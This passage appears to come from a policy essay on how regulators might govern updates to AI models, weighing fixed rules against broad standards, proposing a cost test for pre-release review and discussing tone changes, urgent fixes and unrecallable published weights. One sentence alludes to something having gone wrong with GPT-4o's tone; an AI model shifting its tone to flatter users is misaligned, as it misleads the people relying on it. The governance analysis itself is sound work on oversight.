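Only the waiting period is sure to apply before staff start using the model. A plan or a protocol could also cover internal use, but only if its drafters thought to include it. A waiting period does not determine what happens if the tests go badly, so it must be combined with one of the other designs.

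### Which updates suit a rule?

Rules suit updates that are frequent and alike, because a rule written once can settle many cases. They also sort updates more accurately when the relevant result is easy to measure. Fixes for known attacks meet all these conditions. They come often, and testers can check whether the attack still works and whether the model still refuses a fixed list of other dangerous requests, so a short required test is enough.

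A standard suits updates that are rare and varied, or whose effects nobody yet understands. New kinds of tools are one example, until developers have shipped enough of them to learn which dangers recur.

Whether a developer can undo an update matters for a different reason. If it can't, a penalty afterwards won't repair the damage, and a regulator that finds a retrofit too expensive may not order one. Let q be the chance that a review before release prevents a serious fault, L the harm that would remain even after the developer withdrew the update, and D the cost of the delay. Review should come first if

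q × L > D.

For the payment tool, suppose that two weeks' delay costs $2m and a faulty launch to a few customers would do $5m of damage before the developer switched it off. A review would need a 40% chance of preventing the fault to be worth the delay, so a cautious launch is better. For the post-training run, suppose that a month's delay costs $10m and a fault could do $5bn of lasting harm. A review would then be worth the delay if it had a 0.2% chance of preventing the fault.

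Updates that are hard to undo therefore favour a firm rule that nobody may use or release them before a review, but not necessarily a rule about how the reviewers should judge them. This distinction helps when some features of an update favour a rule and others favour a standard. The post-training run, for example, is rare and poorly understood, which favours a standard, but it may be very hard to undo, which favours a rule. A rule can set the earliest date anyone may use the model, who must see the results and which records they receive. The reviewers can then apply a standard to the evidence, including evidence that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

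Changes to a model's tone are frequent and easy to undo but hard to measure. Delaying each one for a month would be impractical, and no single score would have captured what was wrong with GPT-4o. A rule could require the developer to log every change, release it to a small group first and keep the old version ready to restore. A broad standard could also require the developer to act on signs of harm, with regulators checking the logs afterwards.

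An urgent fix to a dangerous model is harder to govern, because both delay and haste can do lasting damage. The developer can sometimes avoid the choice by switching off the affected feature while it tests the fix. If it can't, emergency permission to release the fix early should expire after, say, ten days unless the fix has passed the skipped tests.

The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewers still disagree at the deadline. Release is a sensible default for an update that the developer can withdraw within minutes, but the default should be to wait if nobody can recall the update, as with published weights.
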